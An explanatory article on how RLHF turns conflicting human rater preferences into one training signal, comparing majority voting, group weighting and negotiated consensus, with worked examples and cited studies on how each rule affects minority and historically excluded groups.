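# Weighting, majority voting and negotiated consensus as ways to combine conflicting human preferences in AI training

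## From many people's judgements to one model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. These people, called raters, often disagree, but training requires a single signal. Developers therefore need an aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns conflicting preferences into one result. They can take a majority vote among raters, give some raters' judgements more weight than others', or use a consensus negotiated by people or their representatives. The choice matters most to small groups and groups that institutions have long excluded, because a rule that is harmless when raters think alike can erase a minority's view altogether.

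### How comparisons train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. After this stage, it continues a question as readily as it answers one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with treaties and calendar facts. A model with further training replies in two sentences and stops.

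The classic form of that further training follows the recipe OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The developers first show the model well-made examples of questions with answers. Raters then make comparisons, in each of which one rater judges one response to a prompt to be better than another. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores any response. Finally, they have the language model write many responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. At this last stage, the language model can be thought of as a policy, a probability distribution over the responses it might give to each prompt.

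The scores rest on a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out. If responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the probability that a rater prefers y to z is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give an even chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Each comparison adds one term to the sum that training minimises, so a rater who submits ten times as many comparisons has ten times the influence, unless developers correct for this.

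For the policy, developers maximise the average score of its responses minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In the ideal case the outcome is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y)),

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose y leads z by one point. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of y against z by about 2.7; with β = 5, by about 148. A small fault in how the scores combine people's views can thus become a large one in the model's behaviour, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

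Many developers now skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the policy directly on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. DPO scores each response by how much its probability under the policy has changed relative to the starting model, and training widens the gap in this score between the response the rater chose and the one the rater rejected. The method is simpler and takes less compute, but it doesn't solve the aggregation problem, because someone still has to decide which response in each pair counts as preferred when raters disagree.

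A model's later training no longer relies only on human comparisons. Lambert describes RLHF as one component alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program can verify the result. Comparisons are used for tone, tact, style and the handling of sensitive requests, where people differ. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they run it, so outsiders often cannot tell which aggregation rule a commercial model was trained with.

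### Where developers settle disagreement

Standard RLHF methods assume that everyone's judgements reflect one true reward function, with some noise, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) observes. They therefore treat disagreement between raters as measurement error rather than a real difference in preferences. This does little harm where raters mostly agree, but more where judgements differ between groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found such differences by gender, politics and ethnicity in the United States and Germany. Somebody then has to decide whose judgement prevails, and that choice can be made at several points in the process, knowingly or not.

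Much of the narrowing from many people's judgements to one model happens before the first comparison, when developers choose the raters. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the stakeholder population, everyone the system will affect, from the far smaller group that developers ask, who are often recruited from crowdwork platforms. Screening can narrow this group further. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers selected raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements, with a soft threshold of 75%, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's work from the same year as InstructGPT, in which researchers chose raters for the sophistication of their dialogues and did not filter them by agreement.

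Developers must next decide how to record the judgements as labels. If five raters judge the same pair and split three to two, a developer can keep all five comparisons or record only the majority's choice. Many prominent projects do the latter, according to Halpern and colleagues. The label's format can also hide disagreement when some raters prefer neither option. In Mushkani's *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), people in Montréal evaluated an image model after DPO training on local preferences about public space, and they chose "neutral" in 52.4% of 2,100 comparisons. A label that allows only a winner and a loser would have forced a choice in those cases or discarded the judgements.

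Designers also choose how much weight each judgement gets, even if they only keep the default of counting each one once. *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes an imaginary assistant that learns from the past reviews of a large scientific conference. If every review counts once, senior researchers, staff of leading institutions and native English speakers dominate because they write the most reviews. A designer could instead give each reviewer the same total weight, or fix the weight of each group of reviewers, though the estimates would be noisier.

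The loss function, which training minimises, determines how any remaining conflict is resolved. When comparisons contradict each other, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses much as the Borda rule does, by how often people prefer each response to the other options, averaged over people.

Some developers use human judgement at an earlier stage, by having people write principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people draw up a list of principles and a language model compares responses against them, so people disagree about what the principles should say instead of how to rate responses. Conitzer and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers put their first list together in what they called "a fairly ad-hoc way". In a later variant, collective constitutional AI, an outside group meant to be representative chooses the principles.

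Whether any of these choices is a mistake depends on what raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that technical papers tend to conflate. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so a dissenting rater is wrong and an unrepresentative pool is no defect. In the second, raters supply evidence. A majority of independent raters is a reasonable guide to a plain fact, but if the question is what a community thinks, the split between raters is the finding, and a majority label erases it. In the third, raters hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature drawn from the public, so the aggregation rule has to be fair as well as accurate. Complaints that a group has no voice in a model have most force under the third role and some under the second. If a company selects raters to mimic its staff, that procedure does not give it the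 authority to present the result as the public's view.

### Two senses of historical exclusion

A historically excluded group is one that has long been kept out of the institutions, records or rater pools that shaped present data and norms. The term covers groups that are missing, or nearly missing, from the rater pool. It also covers groups whose members are in the pool, even in proportion to their share of the population, when past injustice has shaped the norms they judge by, the data the model learned from and the options they choose between.

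*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) makes nearly this distinction between representation bias and historical bias. In its example, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose program rates job candidates sees women score badly and also collects more data on women. This doesn't help, because the program learned from human ratings, and more ratings from the same source have the same bias. Historical bias in the strict sense remains even when measurement is perfect. In 2018, women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, and an image search that returned 5% women would be accurate but still open to objection.

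The second problem arises in preference training in several ways. Preferences can be "adapted to oppressive conditions" (Neuman, 2026, *Justice After Identity*), so people who have learned to expect little may rate a poor answer as good enough. The pretraining text is also skewed, because affluent and well-connected populations write and preserve more of it, and marginalised groups often appear in it as outsiders describe them. Finally, raters can only compare the responses they are shown. If the model never drafts an answer that takes a group's concern into account, no weighting of that group's comparisons can select one.

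There is limited evidence that having many raters from a group does not ensure that a model will resemble them. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely four small open models resembled the raters of a dataset on offensive comments. Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in the pool, with 169 raters, yet they were the furthest from all four models when each model's profile was built from three other datasets. About 22% of them were among the quarter of raters nearest to the model, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The researchers suspect that the pretraining text caused the mismatch, but all four models had also been through instruction training, which may have introduced it. Nobody had trained these models on this pool, so the result cannot show that adding raters fails to help.

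A missing group and a disadvantaged one may need different remedies. Once someone has decided which population the model should serve, the target for a missing group is fairly clear. Developers can recruit more of its members, or give more weight to the few in the pool, until the group has its share. Suresh and Guttag warn that even a representative sample can contain too few members of a very small group for a model to learn from. For a group that is present but disadvantaged, census figures don't show how much influence would make up for the past. Extra weight might help if the group's judgements are sound but outnumbered. It would do little about missing options, and if the group's preferences have adapted to bad conditions, it would amplify that adaptation. New responses, rewritten principles or direct talks between groups may do more. Neuman asks whether voices should count equally or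 by population, vulnerability, expertise or historical exclusion, and finds no neutral answer.

### Three rules and a running example

For each item, majority voting keeps only the label that most raters chose. Every rater has one vote, and the training data doesn't record the votes for other labels.

Weighting keeps everyone's comparisons but counts some more than others. Population weighting counts each group in proportion to its share of a target population, while corrective weighting counts a historically excluded group for more than that share.

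In negotiated consensus, people or their representatives reach an agreement by discussion, redrafting or bargaining, and the model is then trained on what they agreed. *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) proposes one such method and reports on work with 35 Montréal residents. Wheelchair users, for example, gave the lowest accessibility score to a street that some other participants had given the highest. The method would identify persistent conflicts, check whether a design change could remove part of them, and have people bargain over the weights for the rest.

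Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish whose preferences count from what the model should do with them. Instead of settling a disagreement, the model might lay out several views, adopt a perspective on request, or give each answer as often as people in a population would. The rules above apply when training has to favour one response over the others.

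An invented case helps compare these methods. Group M makes up 60% of a population, and group E, which has historically been excluded, makes up the other 40%. The rater pool, meaning everyone who rated responses for the dataset, is 80% M and 20% E. A prompt asks for a short history of a town, and E's concern is that the founders drove its ancestors off the land. Response P answers but ignores that concern, response C answers and accommodates it, and response R refuses to answer.

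| Group | Share of population | Share of rater pool | Ranking, best first | Utility of P | Utility of C | Utility of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60% | 80% | P, C, R | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| E | 40% | 20% | C, R, P | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

E faces exclusion in both senses. It has half its proper share of the pool, and the model learned from the town's written record, which came mostly from M. For simplicity, the example assumes that each group is unanimous, though no real group is. Both groups prefer C to R, but they disagree about the other two pairs.

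The utilities measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. For a member of M, a utility of 0.7 for C means that getting C for certain is as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of P and a 30% chance of R. For a member of E, a refusal is as good as a coin toss between C and P. Raters' comparisons don't record this strength, because someone in M who marks P above C makes the same mark whether the difference is trivial or enormous. Adding utilities across the groups also requires assuming that the step from worst to best is worth as much to a member of M as to a member of E, which neither group's choices can confirm.

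## Majority voting on each label

Two old theorems support majority voting, one about fairness and one about accuracy, and it takes few resources to run. Its drawback is that it discards every outvoted judgement.

### The case for a majority vote

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must be anonymous, so exchanging two people's ballots changes nothing. It must be neutral between the options, so if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too. And it must be responsive, meaning that if the result is a tie and one person moves towards an option, that option wins, and an option that is already winning still wins if it gains support.

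To prove this, suppose three raters choose P, three choose C, and the rule declares P the winner. If all six switch sides, neutrality requires C to win. But each response still has three votes, and under anonymity only the number of votes matters, so P must win again. This contradiction shows that an even split has to be a tie. If one rater then moves from C to P, responsiveness makes P the winner, and P still wins if more raters move the same way.

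Weighting raters by group therefore means giving up anonymity, because exchanging ballots between a member of M and a member of E would change the result. This needs a justification, and the running example provides one. M makes up 80% of the raters but only 60% of the population, so treating raters equally gives M more weight than its share of the people the model will serve.

May's theorem covers only two options. With three, majorities can form a cycle. If a third of people rank three responses x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Dasgupta and Maskin extend the case for majority rule to any range of preferences for which some voting rule can satisfy a longer list of conditions, including that nobody gains by misreporting a preference. The running example has no cycle because P beats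 both C and R by a majority, so an objection to P can't rest on a voting paradox.

The argument that majority voting improves accuracy goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and each of three raters independently has a 70% chance of giving it. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five such raters reach 83.7% and eleven reach 92.2%. As the number of raters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. But the theorem applies only when raters are right more often than not. If each had only a 40% chance, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single rater.

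It also needs independence. Raters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share a language, a way of seeing the problem or a piece of misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) treats such common causes as the main flaw in Condorcet's version. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on most items, but one item in six contains something misleading, and on those items they are right only 20% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 76.4% of the time, but no panel, however large, can exceed 83.3%, because adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading items. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that, allowing for common causes and provided that raters are competent more often than not, larger groups still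 do better than smaller ones but usually don't approach certainty.

Jury theorems are about finding the correct option, so they help only when there is one. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast this aim with representing people's preferences fairly. Which aim applies depends largely on the wording of the question. Raters asked which response they prefer are reporting on themselves, whereas raters asked which response gets the town's founding date right are answering a factual question, which a vote can help to settle. Members of E who choose C over P are stating a preference, so being outnumbered by members of M doesn't correct a mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann also mention a hybrid view, on which there are facts about what is better but they are specific to a group. On that view, M and E may both be right, each about its own case, but a pooled vote returns only M's answer.

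Majority voting is easier to defend on practical grounds. Counting votes takes almost no computation, and developers don't need to know who the raters are, so they have no demographic data to collect or protect. But voting requires more than one rater per comparison, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that adding a second would roughly double the cost of labelling. They assume that developers usually pay for only one. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Halpern and colleagues' finding that many prominent projects use majority labels, though practice may differ between companies.

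### How a vote shrinks a minority view

The arithmetic behind the jury theorem applies to tastes as well as facts. In the example's pool, E makes up 20% of the raters. If three raters are drawn at random from that pool for each pair of responses on which M and E disagree, such as P and C, E's preference wins only if at least two of the three belong to E. The probability of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so a view held by a fifth of the raters wins about a tenth of these labels.

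| Raters per item | Labels won by a view that 20% of raters hold | Labels won by a view that 40% of raters hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 24.7% |

Adding raters to each item is a standard way to improve data, and it works for factual questions, but it makes things worse for E. If a developer moves from one rater per item to eleven, E's share of the disputed labels falls from 20% to about 1%.

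The loss also falls very unevenly on individual raters. With three raters per item, the other two outvote a member of E whenever both belong to M. On questions where the groups differ, this excludes 64% of E members' judgements from the training data, compared with only 4% of M members' judgements.

A developer who notices the imbalance after the vote cannot correct it with weights, because a weight can only multiply what is still in the data. For an item that two members of M and one member of E rated, the file holds one label for P and no record of the vote for C. When the same dispute recurs across many prompts, some labels for C survive, and counting each of them about 5.7 times would raise C to 40% of the total weight, which is E's share of the population. But the developer would need to know which labels express E's view and how many the vote had removed, and a file of majority labels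 contains neither. Developers therefore have to weight the individual judgements before counting the votes.

### Ranking responses by majorities won

When a very large number of raters label each pair, the random selection of raters no longer affects the result, and the larger side wins every label. The votes in the example are as follows.

| Pair | Vote in the rater pool | Vote in the population | Majority label |
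|---|---|---|---|
| P against C | 80% for P | 60% for P | P |
| P against R | 80% for P | 60% for P | P |
| C against R | 100% for C | 100% for C | C |

Xiao and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on labels like these ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which scores each option by how many rivals it beats in majority votes. At the best fit, a response's predicted chances of beating each rival add up to the number of rivals it beat, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. P has two wins, C has one and R has none. The result is the same in the pool and in the population, although E's share doubles from one to the other. With so many raters per pair, recruiting more members of E would not change any label until they cast more than half of the votes.

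The rule also discards the size of each majority. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes Copeland as counting only whether an option wins or loses each contest. In training, when all the labels for a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so the gap grows until regularisation or the end of training stops it. The reward model can therefore become about as sure that P is better than C, which 40% of the population dispute, as that C is better than R, which nobody disputes.

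Majority voting also discards how strongly people feel. A member of M loses only 0.3 by getting C instead of P, while a member of E loses 1 by getting P instead of C. If one accepts adding utilities across the groups, C gives the population an average of 0.82 and P gives 0.60, but the majority still chooses P.

Xiao and colleagues consider the Copeland rule an improvement on standard training. It always ranks first an option that beats every rival by a majority (a Condorcet winner), whereas training on all the individual votes doesn't guarantee this. They suggest majority labels for developers who collect several judgements per comparison. They also prove that training on exactly one judgement per comparison gives the same guarantee, but the "majority" is then a single person. The guarantee applies only to the recorded comparisons, which may not reflect the preferences of the whole pool.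 One time in five, the lone rater who compares P with C will be a member of E. C then beats both its rivals in the data and comes first, even though most of the pool would have chosen P.

These results also assume that the reward model can give each response any score, but real reward models have to generalise from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) considers linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that, with such a model, any rule that depends only on majority preferences must sometimes fail to rank one response above another even though everybody prefers it. A linear reward model trained on majority labels could therefore fail to rank C above R, even though this is the one judgement on which M and E agree.

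### Averaging preferences instead of votes

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) summarises mathematical work by Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton on whether a minority does better when developers average people's preferences than when the larger side wins each item. The work starts from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers had proposed estimating a model of each participant's preferences, averaging the models' parameters, and using the averaged model to decide new cases.

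Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analysed a population of two groups, each unanimous, and represented each group's preferences by an arrow of fixed length. The average arrow, weighted by group size, then determines every decision. If everyone reports truthfully, a 30% minority wins less than 30% of the cases on which the groups disagree, and its share falls as the groups' preferences move further apart. For example, if the two arrows are at right angles and new cases vary evenly in all directions, the average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow and 67 degrees from the minority's, so the minority wins about 26% of the disputed cases. It wins about 13% if the arrows are 150 degrees apart, and none if they point in opposite directions.

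The minority does worse when groups can misreport their preferences. A sufficiently large majority whose preferences are not too far from the minority's can then exaggerate its answers until the average matches what it wants, which leaves the minority with no influence. Feffer mentions one alternative that avoids both problems, which is to pick one participant at random and use that person's preferences. This gives each group influence in proportion to its size, but people may not want a randomly chosen stranger to decide for them. Using one randomly chosen rater per item has a similar effect on labels, so a view that 20% of raters hold decides 20% of the labels, as the first row of the earlier table shows.

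### Evidence from disputed hate-speech labels

Most experiments on what majority voting discards use classifiers that detect hateful or offensive text, a task on which raters often have their own reasons to disagree. In 2022 Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argued that majority labels lose information on subjective tasks. They trained models to predict each rater's labels separately, which recovered minority perspectives. In 2023 Fleisig, Abebe and Klein studied statements about a particular group. When members of that group are a minority of the raters, the majority label may be systematically wrong. Modelling the group members' ratings explicitly recovers some of the lost information.

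*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested how far changes in training could undo the damage from majority voting. It used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three raters considered the post harmful but disagreed on whether it was hate speech or only offensive. Raters disagreed most often about offensive posts, splitting on 67.9% of them, compared with 35.5% of normal posts.

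The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained the first on majority labels and the second on soft labels, which keep the proportions of the vote, so a two-to-one split becomes 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output layer, or head, for each of 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged the heads' predictions.

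| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed offensive posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on the hateful/offensive boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The model trained on majority labels was 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones. Soft labels didn't narrow the gap, and separate heads widened it to 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labelling itself is at fault and that developers have to fix it before training.

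The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the study appears to score every model against the majority label. On a disputed post, a model that predicts the dissenting rater's answer counts as wrong, so a method that preserves dissent has little chance of a good score. Even with perfect knowledge of the raters, accuracy would be lower on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. For example, if the pool of raters divided 60 to 40 between two labels on every post, and three raters were drawn at random for each, a classifier that always gave the pool's more popular answer would match the majority label on 77% of unanimous posts and 60% of disputed ones. The random choice of raters would account for that entire 17-point gap.

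Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads also merges the separate views again at the last step, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that per-rater models can recover minority perspectives. They name jury learning as a better test, because it lets developers choose how much each demographic group counts in a prediction. But HateXplain has no information about its raters' backgrounds, so nobody can tell whether the outvoted raters belonged to the groups the posts attacked, and "minority" in the paper's title means only the raters who were outvoted on a given post.

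The confidence figures are more reliable. When the model trained on majority labels was wrong about whether a post was hateful or offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%, while the model with separate heads gave 49.5%. A moderation system that sends uncertain cases to a person would send fewer of these posts if it had learned from majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that reward models behave the same way, but this has not been established.

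### Telling dissent from error

Defenders of voting can reply that some disagreement is error. *Aggregation*, another chapter from the Stanford course on learning from human preferences, lists reasons why a rater's answer may not reflect a settled view. People tire during long sessions, and their answers vary with mood, the wording of the question and the examples they have just seen. If a developer keeps every dissenting label, these errors stay in the data along with sincere objections.

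The number of disputed items can't be used to tell rater error from sincere disagreement. If everyone in a pool agrees on the right label for each item, but each rater makes a random mistake one time in five, three raters will split on 48% of items. They will also split on 48% of items if nobody makes mistakes and a fifth of the pool sincerely holds the other view. Majority voting cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 10.4% in the first pool, and cuts the minority's share of labels by the same amount in the second.

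Keeping rater identifiers can help a developer tell random mistakes from sincere disagreement. Random mistakes are scattered across all raters, while a sincere minority consists largely of the same people each time. Demographic data can show whether the disagreement follows group lines. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cites research in which raters were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial identity, a pattern that carelessness would not produce. But a stable pattern doesn't prove that the dissent is sincere, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions will also keep giving the same odd answers.

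Raters' reasons provide a more direct check on whether dissenters were paying attention. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that led them to their label, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive. They measured overlap as the number of words both raters had marked, divided by the number marked by at least one of them. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the dissenters had not been paying attention, we would expect them to mark different words.

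This is good evidence that many of them had read the same passage and drawn the line in different places, but it doesn't rule out every kind of error. Even a hurried reader notices a slur, so two people can mark the same word while one of them misses that the writer was quoting it. Muhumuza and colleagues say that with three raters per post, they can't rule out that a particular two-to-one split came from one misreading. They propose replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale, such as 1 to 5, and predict that raters would then disagree less at the boundary.

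Quality checks can also remove dissent before anyone counts the votes. Many projects judge raters partly by how often they agree with others, which treats an unusual view as poor work. Munir and colleagues find that raters in insecure jobs may give the answer they think the client wants, because disagreeing could cost them money. Where that happens, the votes understate the disagreement even if the project keeps every one.

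## What reward training does with disagreement left in the data

A developer who keeps every comparison, including the outvoted ones, must still reduce them to one score per response. With the usual loss function, training works much like a Borda count, which scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

### The voting rule inside the loss function

The Bradley–Terry loss has one term for every comparison in the data:

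loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

A term is large when the losing response has much the higher score, and close to zero when the winner leads by a wide margin. Suppose that a share p(y, z) of raters prefer response y to response z, and that raters compare every pair equally often. A slight increase in r(y) then changes this pair's part of the loss at a rate proportional to

(predicted chance that y beats z) − p(y, z).

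Where the loss is lowest, these rates add up to zero across all of y's rivals. So for every response y,

sum of y's predicted chances of beating each rival = sum of the shares of raters who prefer y to each rival.

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, counted per rater. Adding one half to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself, makes the left-hand side the same function of r(y) for every response. This function always increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

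Halpern and colleagues trace a version of this equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for RLHF with data from people who have different preferences. They call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the comparisons but is never given to the reward model. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

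For every 100 raters in the example's pool, P gets 80 votes against C and 80 against R, for a Borda score of 160. C gets 20 votes against P and 100 against R, for a score of 120. R gets only E's 20 votes against P, for a score of 20. P therefore wins, and the best-fitting rewards are about 2.60 for P, 1.89 for C and 0 for R.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
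| P against C | 80% | 67% |
| P against R | 80% | 93% |
| C against R | 100% | 87% |

None of the predictions matches the data, because three scores on a single scale can't reproduce all three percentages. The model gives a higher probability to P beating a refusal than to C beating one, even though a fifth of the raters prefer the refusal to P and none prefer it to C.

### Compromise, duplicates and false reports

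A response can get a high Borda score without being many people's favourite, as long as most people prefer it to most of the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe this as breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support. The rule tends to choose compromises and rank polarising responses low. Critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

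C is a compromise in this sense because neither group ranks it last. It loses in the example only because M makes up more than two thirds of the pool. If M made up between half and two thirds, C would have the higher Borda score, but majority labels would still favour P. A minority with an acceptable compromise can therefore do better when the developer keeps the disagreement in the data.

The Borda score also depends on which other responses the raters see. Suppose the model drafts four differently worded refusals instead of one, and comparisons between refusals don't count. P gets 80 votes against C and 80 against each refusal, for a total of 400. C gets 20 against P and 100 against each refusal, for a total of 420, so C now comes first even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. This can easily happen by accident, because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer.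 Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives a response less weight when other responses are similar to it. Developers still have to specify how to measure similarity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If M had 60 of every 100 raters, C would beat P by 140 votes to 120. But if the members of M pretended to prefer R, the refusal, to C, then C's total would fall to 80, R's would rise to 100, and P would win with 120.

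### From a small lead to near-certainty

Policy training can make a model give one response almost always, even when that response has only a slightly higher reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups that make up one half plus ε and one half minus ε of the population, where ε is tiny. Each group prefers a different one of two responses. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained policy always gives the larger group's preferred response. If a few people change sides and the other group becomes larger, the trained policy always gives the other response.

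The penalty reduces this effect by an amount that depends on β, the strength of the training. If the groups are 51% and 49% and the starting model gives the two responses equally often, the fitted rewards differ by only 0.04.

| β | How often the policy gives the response that 51% prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 98% |

In the town-history example, P's reward is about 0.7 higher than C's. If the starting model gives all three responses equally often, a model trained with β = 1 gives P 64% of the time, C 32% and R 5%. With β = 5, it gives P 97% of the time and C 3%. The 20% of raters in group E still have some influence on the rewards, but almost none on what users see.

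One remedy is to set the strength of the training so that the policy's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a penalty intended to do this for prompts that have no single correct answer. The resulting probabilities are only as accurate as the reward model. In the example, this remedy would give the β = 1 figures, so the model would refuse 5% of the time even though a refusal is nobody's first choice.

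### Giving each view its share

Kim and colleagues propose a formal standard called population-proportional alignment. Let w(y) be the share of people whose favourite response is y. A policy meets the standard at level α if it gives every response y with a probability of at least α × w(y). At α = 1 the policy matches the shares exactly, while at α = 0 nothing is guaranteed and some people's favourite may never appear. In the example, a fully proportional policy gives P 60% of the time and C 40%.

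The 60/40 policy is fair in one sense, but the two groups wouldn't choose it if they could bargain. Under it, a member of M gets an average utility of 0.88 and a member of E gets 0.40, for a population average of 0.69. If the model always gave C, the average would be 0.82, because M likes C nearly as much as P. The standard counts only first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so it leaves out acceptable second choices.

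Exact proportionality also can't be recovered from pairwise data alone. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. In a second population, half ranks them y, x, z and half z, x, y. Every pairwise vote splits evenly in both populations, so their comparison data look identical, even though nobody in the first population ranks y first and half of the second does.

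The comparisons do provide an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is a given response, y. Everyone in this group prefers y to each of its rivals, so the group can't be larger than y's smallest share of the vote in any pairwise contest. Kim and colleagues' method calculates this limit for every response and sets the policy's probabilities in proportion to the limits. In the example's pool, P's smallest share is 80%, C's is 20% (against P) and R's is zero (against C), so the policy gives P 80% of the time and C 20%. This split is exactly proportional to the pool, but it reproduces the pool's underrepresentation of E. To reach 60/40, a developer would have to know the population shares and correct for them.

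The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can never raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 this way, and the limit is often lower. In the example, neither group could gain anything.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and then on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The win rate in the table is how often people prefer the policy's film to a random one, or its answer to the original model's. The baseline is standard reward training for films and DPO for the language model.

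| Test | Win rate, proportional method | α, proportional method | Win rate, baseline | α, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 0.49 | 77.8% | 0 |
| Favourite colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Answers for different levels of expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Answers in different styles | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

In the film results, proportionality lowered the win rate by about 18 percentage points. The evidence on language models is weaker because the researchers simulated the colour preferences and used another model, GPT-4.1, to make the comparisons for expertise and style. Even with the proportional method, the people who favoured one of the colours got only about 9% of their proportional share. Developers can adjust a setting in the method to trade some proportionality for a higher win rate, but they can't have both in full. Kim and colleagues prove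 that no rule can both guarantee an α above zero and always choose a response that beats every rival by a majority.

### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda score and should get the higher reward. A linear reward model trained on individual comparisons can fail to meet even this minimal requirement, as can one trained on majority labels. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses.

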